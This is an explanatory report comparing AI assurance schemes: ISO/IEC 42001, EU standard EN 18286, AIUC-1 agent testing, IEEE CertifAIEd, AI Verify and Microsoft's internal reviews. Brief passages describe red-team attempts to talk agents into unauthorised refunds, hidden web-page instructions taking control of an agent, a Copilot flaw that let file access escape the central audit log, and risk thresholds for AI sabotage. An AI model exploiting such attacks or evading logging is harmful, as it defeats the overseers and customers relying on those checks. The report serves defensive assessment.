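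Anthropic announced its accredited certificate in January 2025, and the other large developers on CEPA's list hold one too. Reliable figures for the total number of certified firms are harder to find. The IAF CertSearch database is for accredited certificates, so a count from it would miss firms that used an unaccredited body. A total would also count a certificate for one small team the same as one for a large developer's whole product range.

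### A standard written for a law

EN 18286, by contrast, originated in the AI Act, whose Article 17 requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to have a quality management system. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard that would spell out what this means. *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, by the blogger adamleonsmith, reports that the Commission made its request in May 2023, the project was approved in October 2024, and a draft was open for public comment from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. Seventeen outside organisations, including a trade union confederation and a network of equality bodies, had partner or liaison status with the standards committee.

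EN 18286 was approved in June 2026 and published in July. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits the European consumer organisation ANEC with pressing for clear requirements from the start. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* announced the publication with the words "This standard changes everything". That is an exaggeration, because many of the Act's hardest requirements are left to other standards, which the same committee was still preparing when it circulated the draft of EN 18286.

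The main structural difference is that EN 18286 is tied to particular AI systems. The October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), defines scope as the AI systems that the quality management system covers, together with its boundaries. The hiring vendor would have to name the ranking tool. The vendor would also keep one set of documents describing how it works in general, and separate technical documentation and instructions for each system. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of the published version, says the standard is primarily for organizations that supply high-risk systems or put them into service.

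The draft covers each system from design to retirement. Before selling the ranking tool, the vendor has to translate the law into specific requirements for it, then test it against numerical limits or other verifiable measures set in advance. The vendor also has to define how it collects, labels, stores and filters data, and how it destroys or archives data when it retires the tool. In an example about a hiring system, the draft calls it essential to consult workers and their representatives about which effects to look for, but the general provision on consultation uses "should", which in a standard means a recommendation.

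After the sale, the vendor has to gather information on how the tool performs, including feedback from inside and outside the company and from the people affected. If it needs the retailer's help to monitor the tool, it may have to write monitoring duties into the instructions. If a serious incident is probably linked to the tool, the vendor must tell the authorities within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died and two if the incident involves critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could qualify.

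The committee borrowed heavily from ISO/IEC 42001. An annex matches the clauses of the two standards, several paragraphs are adapted from ISO/IEC's, and the passage on documenting nonconformities is identical. But a nonconformity has wider consequences under the European draft. If the vendor discovers that it trained one version of the ranking tool on unchecked data, it has to consider whether the same failure affects its other products. It also has to inform affected customers and, as applicable, the authorities, and may have to withdraw or recall the tool. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the vendor could deal with the failure internally and show the auditor its records at the next visit.

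### Whose risk counts

The two standards also define risk differently. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty", which may be good or bad. A firm identifies what could help or hinder its own AI objectives, then assesses the consequences for itself, individuals and society. The draft EN 18286 defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Harm means injury, damage to health, property or the environment, or interference with fundamental rights.

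Suppose the vendor worries that its largest customer may leave if the tool becomes slower, and that the tool may rank older applicants too low. Under ISO/IEC 42001, both are AI risks. The vendor scores them against criteria it wrote itself, so it could decide that losing the customer is more urgent. Under the European draft, only the harm to older applicants counts as a risk. Losing the contract is a commercial problem, and making the tool faster would not reduce the harm.

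ISO/IEC 42001 requires firms to assess the impact of their AI systems on individuals and society. But a firm can write a thorough assessment, conclude that some applicants will lose out, and have a manager accept the remaining risk, provided that this is consistent with the firm's criteria. The European draft also leaves the provider to judge whether a risk is acceptable, but the provider must do so within a system that meets the AI Act's rules on risk management, and an authority can demand to see the reasoning.

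### Why the EU did not use ISO/IEC 42001

When the Commission made its request, ISO/IEC 42001 was nearly finished. Adopting it would have saved time and let companies use one management system for both customers worldwide and European law. But according to adamleonsmith, the AI Office, the Commission's department for the AI Act, indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the Act's final text.

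The mismatch comes partly from the differences in scope and risk described above. The AI Act is a product safety law, so an authority needs to know whether a particular system is acceptable. It can't establish that from a certificate for an organisation, with a boundary that the organisation drew. "Quality" also has a narrower meaning in EN 18286 than in ordinary business standards. CEN-CENELEC use it to mean compliance with the Act's requirements and contrast this with ISO 9001, the general quality standard, where it includes customers' expectations. Meeting those expectations doesn't ensure compliance, since a retailer may be very happy with a ranking tool that breaks the law.

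The statement of applicability was another obstacle. As adamleonsmith explains, a standard that supports the AI Act cannot let providers make arbitrary choices, such as selecting from a list of controls. If firms could satisfy the law by choosing their own controls, two providers of similar hiring tools could have different legal duties because one had written a less strict risk assessment. ISO/IEC 42001 is flexible enough for a charity, a bank and an AI developer to use, but that flexibility makes it poorly suited to defining a legal duty.

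European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC 42001 in 2026. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) explains that the European and British version has the same requirements as the 2023 original. EVS's *Information technology* (2026), the Estonian standards body's entry for its own edition, lists no directive or regulation connected with the standard. The letters "EN" in the name mean that it is a European standard. They don't give it any effect under the AI Act, though a buyer who sees them on a vendor's website could easily think they do.

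### What legal effect EN 18286 has

A European standard gains legal effect when the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it reviews the finished standard and, if the assessment is favourable, adopts a decision to publish the reference. Manufacturers that rely on the cited standard are then presumed to comply with the corresponding legislation, which is known as a presumption of conformity. They can still choose another method, but they must show that it meets the law.

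The Commission appears to have cited EN 18286 in October 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, lists Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 on harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems and gives 14 October 2026 as the date the standard became applicable. Providers should check the entry in the Official Journal, because the Commission can cite a standard with restrictions and can later withdraw the reference, which ends the presumption of conformity.

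The presumption also extends only to the requirements that a cited standard covers, as the European Commission notes in its revised request for standards. An annex to the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 matches the draft's clauses almost entirely to Article 17 and to Article 72, on monitoring after sale. The draft covers the duty to have a risk management system only if the provider's system also complies with Article 9, whose requirements the draft does not spell out. The requirements for the AI system itself are in Articles 9 to 15 and include data governance, human oversight and accuracy.

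If the hiring vendor follows EN 18286, it is presumed to manage quality as the law requires, but not to have good enough training data. The draft standard requires the vendor to have procedures for data but refers to two separate standards, on dataset quality and on bias, for the details. Both were unfinished when the draft appeared. So neither EN 18286 nor ISO/IEC 42001 settles whether it is enough for 15% of the CVs to come from people over fifty.

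### Who carries out the legal assessment

The AI Act has three main routes for conformity assessment, and the choice depends on what the system does.

For most uses on the Act's list of high-risk applications, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the provider follows a procedure called internal control. It checks its own quality management system against Article 17 and its technical documentation against the requirements for the AI system, then signs a declaration. No outsider has to approve anything beforehand, but an authority can ask for the documents later.

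Biometric systems, such as those that identify people from their faces, are the exception on that list. A notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for such work, may have to assess both the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation. It then monitors the approved management system and assesses changes to it, as adamleonsmith describes. The provider can choose internal control instead only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or equivalent Commission specifications, to the requirements for the system itself. EN 18286 alone would not be enough, because it is mainly about how the provider manages its work.

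AI in a product already subject to EU safety law, such as a medical device, goes through that product's existing procedure. Many medical devices already need a notified body's approval, and that body also considers the AI requirements. Under EN 18286, the manufacturer can add the new requirements to its existing management system instead of creating a second one.

Somewhat oddly for the retailer, a voluntary ISO/IEC 42001 certificate involves an outside auditor, while the compulsory assessment of a hiring tool does not. One reason is that notified bodies for AI are new, and sending every hiring tool through one could create a long queue. Another is that a provider can be penalized for a false declaration, whereas a firm that loses a voluntary certificate may lose only some business. But a careless provider faces no outside check before its tool reaches customers.

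### The new dates

The AI Act's rules for the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal nine days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI in products already subject to safety law by a year, to 2 August 2028.

Late standards were one of the stated reasons for the postponement. The European Union explains in the Regulation's preamble that compliance had become more burdensome than expected because of delays in preparing standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements. Without the postponement, providers would have had to work out for themselves what the Act's broad requirements meant, and then perhaps redo that work when the standards arrived. EN 18286 came out only about three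 weeks before the original deadline.

According to the preamble, the changes are also meant to simplify compliance without lowering protection. That may be true of the rules themselves, but the high-risk rules won't yet protect a candidate whom a hiring tool ranks unfairly in early 2027, as they would have under the original timetable. Until those rules apply, the retailer can require compliance with EN 18286 in the contract. A vendor that plans to stay in the European market has a reason to agree, since it will need the same procedures later.

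### Which of the four questions each standard answers

For the hiring tool, the two standards provide different evidence and rely on different people to check it.

| Question | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | EN 18286 under internal control |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule exist? | Yes. An outside auditor has read it. | Yes, in the provider's documents, which authorities can demand. |
| Does the company follow it? | Partly. The auditor has sampled records within the scope. | The provider checks this itself. |
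| Does the system behave as claimed? | Not directly. The auditor may see test records but does not test the tool. | The provider must test the tool against limits that it sets in advance. |
| How do the people affected fare? | The firm's impact assessment contains a forecast. | The provider must monitor use and report serious incidents. |

EN 18286 goes further on the last two questions, but a vendor can sell a hiring tool without having anyone outside the company confirm the answers. A retailer could reasonably ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with the ranking tool in its scope, along with the test results and monitoring plan that EN 18286 requires. This would give the retailer an independent opinion on how the vendor works, but only the vendor's own figures on how the tool performs. To get those figures checked, it would need a certificate that involves testing the product.

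Neither standard would have stopped the retailer's recruiters from phoning only the first ten people in the ranking. But EN 18286 might have required the vendor to tell the retailer in its instructions to record whom the recruiters phoned. If the retailer had shared those records, the vendor would have learned that eight of the ten were men. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the vendor could have foreseen the problem in its impact assessment, but whether anyone later counted the calls would have depended on the controls it chose.

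## Certificates based on testing a product: AIUC-1, IEEE CertifAIEd and others

AIUC-1, a certificate introduced in 2025, does involve testing the product. It is for AI agents, which are programs that produce text and also take actions such as issuing a refund or booking an appointment. The hiring vendor's ranking tool may not qualify, because it only sorts CVs. The vendor's scheduling assistant probably would, if it emails candidates and puts interviews in recruiters' calendars. The certificate comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that has raised $40 million, according to Neely's *AIUC $40m* (2026).

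### What AIUC-1 requires

The 15 July 2026 release of the AIUC-1 standard has 51 requirements in six areas. AIUC included the text in its *Response to Consultation*, which it sent that month to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

| Area | Requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Preventing leaks of personal data; keeping customers' data apart |
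| Security | 10 | Resisting attempts to manipulate the agent; blocking unauthorised actions |
| Safety | 12 | Testing before release; preventing harmful or off-topic output |
| Reliability | 4 | Preventing invented facts; restricting which tools the agent can use |
| Accountability | 15 | Approving changes; planning for failures; keeping logs |
| Society | 2 | Preventing misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

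Each requirement comes with controls, the specific things a firm can do to meet it. Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* counts 130 controls, half mandatory and half optional. Which ones apply depends on what the agent can do, so a voice agent faces different requirements from one that writes code.

Some requirements demand less than their titles suggest. For "Prevent catastrophic misuse", the applicant can meet the main control by submitting test results from the developer of the underlying model. AIUC also makes several requirements optional, including monitoring the agent's output for risks, flagging risky output for human review and letting users stop or correct the agent. Two certified agents can therefore differ in safeguards that many buyers would consider basic.

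AIUC-1 gives limited attention to the retailer's original question about fairness. It lists bias as one kind of harmful output, alongside angry replies and offensive content, but makes fairness checks on the agent's output optional. The one benchmark that AIUC names for harmful output is ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. A program could avoid every insult in ToxiGen and still rank women's CVs too low. The vendor could ask for a test of that under a separate requirement for risks the customer defines, but it would have to identify the risk itself.

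### How a firm gets the certificate

The company first chooses which agent to certify. Schellman, an American auditing firm, says that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest. AIUC's staff then look for gaps in the company's policies, safeguards and testing. They also help to close those gaps, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Next, AIUC attacks the live system with thousands of simulated conversations. An outside auditor reviews the controls, and AIUC issues the certificate after considering all the material. The process usually takes four to eight weeks.

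AIUC's submission uses an invented example to show what the auditor and the tester each contribute. An agent that can issue refunds might issue one without authority. The auditor checks that the firm has restricted the agent to approved tools, capped the number or value of transactions and kept a record of each one. The tester then tries to talk the agent into an unauthorised refund. The auditor can confirm that the firm set a cap of, say, £100, but only the test shows whether a persuasive caller can get around it.

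The auditor's work for AIUC-1 can be more technical than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. Sensiba, another American firm, says an AIUC-1 auditor must review the production code, configuration and logs, whereas a client seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may withhold its source code. An AIUC-1 certificate is valid for 12 months. AIUC repeats its tests every quarter, and the auditor returns after a year.

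The number of auditors is growing. Schellman was the first that AIUC accredited, BSI now audits operational controls for the certificate, and Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that in October the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, joined AIUC in offering what they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI agents. The review combines AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 report, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). A buyer could learn about both the vendor's data security and its agent's behaviour from a single engagement.

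BlackLine, whose software handles companies' financial operations, announced its AIUC-1 certificate on 18 November 2026 (Bramwell, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, 2026). Alpharun, which sells AI coaching for sales staff, has an AIUC-1 entry in the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry (*STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, 2025). Of the certified firms, ElevenLabs has published the most about the process.

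### ElevenLabs and its insurance policy

ElevenLabs makes synthetic voices and runs a platform where other companies build agents that talk to customers. In February 2026 it announced that its agents had undergone 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, and that the resulting certificate had allowed it to insure them. The policy, which ElevenLabs described as the first of its kind for voice agents, covers risks such as an agent giving a customer incorrect information.

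The company said the tests confirmed that its agents were robust enough for business use. It did not announce how many tests the agents failed, what counted as a failure, or how much the insurer would pay and for what. Some of this information should exist, because Limebear, who works for ElevenLabs, writes that an applicant receives a full report and that the tests produce pass and fail rates for each category. A prospective customer should ask for those rates, because the number of tests means little without them.

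The certificate also doesn't extend automatically to the agents that customers build. ElevenLabs says that an agent on its platform starts with up to 75% of the requirements already met, and the customer has to meet the rest. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, got its own certificate for an agent that answers enquiries about listings. It took four weeks and less than two hours of its engineers' time to set up the tests. That may be because the platform's safeguards already met most of the requirements, but ElevenLabs sells the platform and helps to write the standard's voice requirements, so it has reasons to present the process as easy.

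### What 5,835 tests can show

Suppose the agents passed every test. This is an assumption, and a generous one, but it gives the strongest conclusion the tests could support.

If an agent fails in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. An agent with a failure rate of one in 1,000 would pass all 5,835 tests only 0.3% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence that the true rate is lower. An agent with a failure rate of one in 10,000 would pass them all 56% of the time, so a clean result can't rule out that rate.

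Statisticians commonly use a 5% threshold. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 5,835 tests, 3/n is about 0.05%. Passing every test would give 95% confidence that the agent fails in fewer than about 510 of every million conversations. The true rate could be zero or close to that limit. ElevenLabs says its platform powers more than three million voice agents. If each took one call, a failure rate at that limit would mean about 1,500 failed calls.

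The limit is much weaker for any one kind of failure. If AIUC divided the tests evenly, each of the 14 categories had about 417, and finding no failures in one category puts its failure rate below about 0.7%, or 7,200 in a million. A hospital mainly worried about leaks of patients' data should use this figure. To be 95% confident about all 14 categories at once, it would have to accept a limit of about 1.3% for each.

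Failures raise the limit, though not drastically if there are only a few.

| Failures in 5,835 tests | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | 510 |
| 1 | 0.08% | 810 |
| 5 | 0.18% | 1,800 |
| 10 | 0.29% | 2,900 |

A tester would need about three million tests without a failure to show that an agent fails less than once in a million conversations. Using human testers for this would be expensive, but a program that generates and grades conversations automatically could more plausibly do it. But the automatic grading can introduce errors. If it misses one failure in five, the upper limit on the agent's failure rate after 5,835 tests with no detected failures rises from 0.051% to 0.064%.

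Lack of independence between the tests could matter more. AIUC bases its scenarios on documented incidents, and an easy way to get thousands of tests is to reword a smaller number of scenarios. If there were 300 scenarios with about twenty versions of each, an agent that handled one version would probably handle most of the others. The tests might then provide little more evidence than 300 independent ones, and the limit would be closer to 1%.

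### Attacks are not ordinary calls

The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the conversations the agent will have. But AIUC's testers deliberately try to make the agent fail, while most people who phone a property website want to know whether a flat is still available.

Tests that attack an agent don't necessarily exaggerate the risk, because ordinary callers cause different problems. They have bad phone lines, change their minds halfway through a sentence and give the wrong street name when asking about a flat. An agent that resists every attempt to extract another customer's address may still tell one caller in a hundred the wrong rent.

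Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, and that real attackers behave like AIUC's testers. A million conversations would then include 1,000 attacks, and a failure rate of 0.05% implies at most about 0.5 successful attacks. That is reassuring about attacks, but it puts no limit on failures in the other 999,000 conversations unless some of the tests resembled them.

The result for attacks is also less reassuring because real attackers, unlike testers, can keep trying until something works and then use the same trick many times. They can invent methods that don't appear in any past incident. AIUC can revise its standard each quarter, partly to keep up with new threats, but a tester who draws on known incidents will usually be somewhat behind.

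A failure rate also gives every failure the same weight. Ten wrong opening times in a million calls would be trivial, but ten unauthorised transfers from customers' bank accounts might not be. The refund cap in AIUC's example limits the damage when a caller does something the tests didn't predict. For serious harms, an auditor's evidence that such a cap exists may be more useful to a buyer than another thousand simulated calls.

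### When the agent changes

The results apply to the system AIUC tested, but agents change often. A firm can change how an agent behaves by switching to a newer underlying model, rewriting its instructions or connecting it to another database. The AIUC submission lists all three among the "material changes" that should lead a bank to reconsider an approval, along with new permissions, a different group of customers and a newly identified capability.

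The standard requires a firm to decide in advance which changes need formal approval. These include changing the model, removing a safeguard and any other change with a significant effect (AIUC's example is a 10% shift in test scores). The firm must test these changes before release, but it does the testing itself, so between AIUC's quarterly tests the buyer depends on the firm's own checks. If the vendor releases a new version of its scheduling assistant every month, AIUC will test about one version in three.

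Quarterly retesting is still much more frequent than an annual surveillance audit. But Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for the latest retest. They should also ask which model version, tools and data the audit covered, because the vendor decides what to submit, and a scope that refers only to "the agent" may not include the version the buyer will use.

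AIUC largely acknowledges these limits. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, it argues that a provider's certificate can't show that a bank has configured a particular agent properly, and that no certificate guarantees safety.

### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. Zeltser considers this combination of roles the most important question about the scheme. He cites Zack Korman, who argues that it creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser also compares it with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and some ratings were far too high.

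AIUC's staff find the gaps in a firm's safeguards, help to close them and then test the result. Under ISO/IEC 42001, separate organisations do most of these jobs, and the auditor is not allowed to help the client prepare. A tester who has advised a firm on its safeguards has some reason to want them to work, and may be less likely to look for problems overlooked in that advice.

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them the opposite incentive. If they certify a careless firm and its agent causes losses, AIUC loses too. Co-founder Rajiv Dattani discusses the insurance in a podcast episode, *AIUC-1*, whose summary says the tester has "skin in the game". Credit rating agencies had no comparable stake, since they didn't have to compensate investors when bonds they had rated highly defaulted.

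How well this works depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. The insurance is tied to Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers share risks, and AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, has said "leading insurers" offer the coverage. Other companies therefore appear to carry at least part of the risk.

In an invented example, AIUC earns 50 from certifying a careless firm. The firm also pays a premium of 100 for insurance, and its AI agent causes 400 in claims on average. If AIUC carries the whole risk, it loses 250 and should refuse the certificate. If other insurers take nine-tenths of both the premium and the claims, AIUC receives 50 plus 10 and pays out 40, so it gains 20. It loses money only if it carries more than a sixth of the risk. If the firm never buys the insurance, AIUC keeps the 50 and bears no claims.

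The other insurers would eventually object if claims were higher than AIUC's tests had led them to expect, and they could stop working with it. That would threaten a business built around insurance, so AIUC has a strong reason to be accurate in the long run. But a start-up that needs customers now may care less about claims that arrive in three years. Insurance for AI agents is also too new for anyone to have a long record of claims to check.

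Even an insurer that carries the whole risk can protect itself without refusing a careless firm a certificate. It can raise the firm's premium from 100 to 400, lower the maximum payout or exclude the most likely losses. The premium then reflects the risk, but the public sees the same certificate that a careful firm holds. Neely suggests that company directors ask who insures their AI suppliers and what the policy excludes, and the answers could well be more informative than the certificate.

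The incentive also extends only to harm that leads to a claim. A customer who loses £50,000 because an agent gave false information has a reason to sue. A job candidate whose message the scheduling assistant misread may never hear back and will probably assume she wasn't good enough, so AIUC would lose nothing even if this happened many times.

None of this shows that AIUC has passed a careless firm. In its submission, AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance and warns that relying on a few assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence". Independent researchers could settle part of the question by repeating a sample of its tests on certified agents and publishing the results.

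### IEEE CertifAIEd

AIUC's method suits failures that a tester can recognise in a single conversation. Bias in a ranking tool shows up only across many decisions.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) runs a certificate, IEEE CertifAIEd, that deals with bias more directly. It has criteria for algorithmic bias, transparency, accountability and privacy. An IEEE-trained assessor first considers what the product does and how serious its possible harms are, which determines the criteria that apply. The company supplies evidence for each criterion, the assessor judges it, and a separate certifier reviews the assessment before the company gets the mark.

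The assessor scores evidence about how the company handled an ethical problem. For the ranking tool, the vendor might show that it identified the groups the tool could disadvantage, set a limit on the difference between them and measured the outcome. Test results count as evidence, but the vendor will often have produced them itself. CertifAIEd covers broader ethical questions than AIUC-1 and puts less emphasis on having an outsider try to break the product.

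IEEE started developing the CertifAIEd criteria in 2018 and now has separate certificates for products and for individual professionals. Papakonstantinou and colleagues regard a joint specification linked to the programme as progress towards measuring the benefits of AI, but question whether firms have enough incentive to adopt it and whether it would work on a large scale.

### AI Verify

Singapore's government launched AI Verify in 2022. It offers a testing framework and free software, and a company that uses them gets a report rather than a certificate. The framework has 11 principles, including fairness, robustness, explainability and human oversight. For some of them, the company answers questions about its processes and provides documents. The software also tests the AI model for fairness, robustness and explainability.

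The ranking tool is close to the kind of model the original software was designed for, which makes predictions from tables of data or images rather than holding conversations. The vendor would load the model and a set of CVs with known outcomes, tell the software which column records sex, and get figures for men and women. If there were 2,000 CVs from each, with similar qualifications on average, and 51% of the men and 49% of the women landed in the top half, the difference could easily be chance. With samples of that size, chance alone produces gaps of up to about three percentage points 95% of the time, so a gap of eight points would need another explanation.

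AI Verify sets no pass mark, so the vendor could use the framework correctly and still publish a report showing the eight-point gap. The report is less convenient than a certificate for a busy buyer, but possibly more useful to one who can interpret it. The main weakness is that the vendor chooses the data and runs the test. A retailer could overcome this by asking for the same test on its own past applicants.

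More than fifty companies had tried the first version by 2023, when Singapore released the software as open source and set up a foundation to develop it. The foundation later added Project Moonshot, a toolkit for testing language models. In 2025 the foundation ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, which brought the testing closer to third-party checking. These numbers show interest in testing, but they can't be compared directly with a count of certificates because anyone can download the software without telling the foundation.

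### The Digital Trust Label

AI Verify's reports and AIUC's audits are meant for buyers, while the Digital Trust Label, from the Swiss Digital Initiative, is meant for the general public. It covers digital services such as apps and websites, whether or not they use AI. An outside auditor checks each service against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Users then see a mark and can look up the details. The first services received the label in early 2022.

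The label covers, among other things, whether users know when they are dealing with an algorithm. This would help a job candidate, who has no influence over which tool the retailer buys and would never see an AIUC-1 report. The label is less informative about whether the algorithm works well. A candidate might learn that software ranks her CV and that the company stores it securely, but not that the software ranks older applicants too low. Experiments can test whether people understand such labels or change what they do because of them.

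### Ten instruments compared

Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten instruments for governing AI, including CertifAIEd and the Digital Trust Label, and rated each as strong, partial or none on several dimensions. Four are especially relevant to a buyer: whether the instrument measures anything, has its results independently verified, covers the system's whole life, and gives the market a recognisable signal.

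| Instrument | Measurement | Assurance | Life cycle | Market signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's recommendation and assessment methods | Strong | Partial | Partial | None |
| OECD principles and guidance | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Strong | Partial | Strong | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Partial | Strong | Strong | None |
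| HELM Safety, a benchmark for models | Strong | Partial | Partial | None |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Digital Trust Label | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong |
| Companies' own responsible AI tools | Strong | None | Partial | None |

Only CertifAIEd and the Digital Trust Label score "strong" on both measurement and assurance, which supports the case for certifying products as well as organisations. The label is also the only instrument with a strong market signal. Papakonstantinou and colleagues say it has documented value in procurement but give no figures.

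These ratings are the researchers' own judgements from reading public documents. They describe what each instrument is designed to do, so a scheme could score well with very few certified products. Nobody checked whether those products worked better than others. Some ratings are also debatable, such as the "strong" for assurance given to the AI Act's high-risk rules, even though the provider of a hiring tool carries out its own assessment. The paper's text mentions eight dimensions, but its results table has seven.

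AIUC-1 and AI Verify are not among the ten. On the same dimensions, AIUC-1 would probably score well on measurement and, because of its quarterly tests, on the life cycle. Its assurance score would depend on whether the scorer considered AIUC independent enough of the firms it certifies. AI Verify, like the companies' own tools, would score high on measurement but low on assurance unless an outsider ran the tests.

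## Internal governance structures as companies describe them

Papakonstantinou and colleagues rated the assurance from companies' own tools as "none", which is a reason for caution about the review offices, safety officers and trusts that companies describe in their published documents. A charter is good evidence of how a company intended a body to work, but weak evidence that it works that way.

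The design of a governance body still matters, because some bodies couldn't restrain a company even if everyone followed the rules. A body's power depends largely on whether it can stop a release, who appoints and removes its members, what information the company must give it, and who can abolish it or change its rules. A committee has little power if it advises only when managers ask and the chief executive can replace its members, however distinguished they are.

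### Microsoft's standard and its review of sensitive uses

Microsoft's internal rules for AI are in its Responsible AI Standard, which dates from 2019. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams recently helped rebuild it, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). One chapter covers AI that Microsoft develops, and a new one covers other firms' AI applications that Microsoft deploys. Some requirements apply to every AI system, and others only in certain cases, for example to agents.

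At Microsoft, employees called champions help product teams follow the Standard day to day. A central Office of Responsible AI works with teams on high-impact cases. The company's president, Brad Smith, and chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead quarterly oversight meetings of a council of vice presidents from across the business. The people in charge of responsible AI also report regularly to a board committee.

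A Microsoft team that wants to release a generative AI feature first answers a few factual questions about it, and an automated system uses the answers to work out which requirements apply. The company conducted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026.

Microsoft gives "sensitive uses" of AI closer scrutiny and requires teams to report them to its Office of Responsible AI. These are cases where a foreseeable use or misuse could greatly affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The company explains this in its entry for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, in which companies describe their own practices. The office has handled over 1,900 such cases since 2019, more than 450 of them in the latest year.

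One recent case was Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings for office workers. The reviewers and Microsoft's in-house attack team worried, among other things, that instructions hidden in a web page could take control of it. The product team made Cowork ask for approval before sending or changing anything the user hadn't already authorised. Cowork also refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance. Microsoft offered it to a limited group of customers in March 2026 and released it generally in June.

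This suggests that a review can change a product, though the product team may have planned some of the safeguards anyway. It is harder to judge how often the office stops a product, because Microsoft's figures count the cases teams submitted, not the ones the office turned down. The office does have some firm power, because it defines a list of restricted uses, and Microsoft's rules for deploying other firms' AI forbid any deployment in a restricted category. Microsoft also said in 2023 that it had declined to build and deploy some applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*.

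Management otherwise controls Microsoft's system. Executives lead the council and can rewrite the Standard, and the office may never hear of a risky product if the team answers the opening questions badly. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to catch such mistakes. The board committee is somewhat independent of management, but informing directors about a programme does not mean that it needs their consent.

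### Operating teams, risk specialists and auditors

Many large companies, especially banks, organise internal checks according to the "three lines" model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional association, last revised in 2020. Operating teams make and sell the product and are responsible for its risks. Risk specialists advise those teams and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors examine whether both groups did their jobs. At Microsoft, the product groups are the operating teams, and the Office of Responsible AI does much of the risk specialists' work.

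At the hiring vendor, engineers would test each version of the ranking tool for differences in how it ranks men and women. A risk specialist would set the largest acceptable difference beforehand and object if a version exceeded it. Some months later, an internal auditor would check a sample of releases, much as an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor does, and ask what the specialist did about any bad results. Unlike the outside auditor, the internal auditor could return at any time.

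Under the model, auditors answer to the board rather than to the managers whose work they examine. They also don't write rules or approve releases, because they would then have to audit their own decisions. Small firms often lack the resources for this separation. If the vendor's head of AI approves each release and also checks whether the approvals were sound, nobody independent is auditing them.

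Auditors also depend on good records. Outside researchers found that an attacker could use Microsoft's Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the central log of users' activity, so an auditor who relied on that log alone would have seen nothing wrong. Another logging system had recorded the activity, which allowed Microsoft to search more than 90 million log entries. Microsoft found no evidence of harm to customers and fixed the fault.

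### Frontier safety policies

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have separate policies for catastrophic risks. These policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could become dangerous without stronger safeguards. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July 2026 sets four such thresholds.

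| What AI systems could do | Main steps that Anthropic plans |
|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Filter dangerous requests, control access and protect the model from theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on detecting the threat |
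| Sabotage important work in organisations that rely on them heavily | Publish its assessment of the systems' abilities, their tendencies and its monitoring |
| Automate or dramatically speed up research, especially AI research | Log and analyse all critical AI development, improve security and get an outside review of its risk report |

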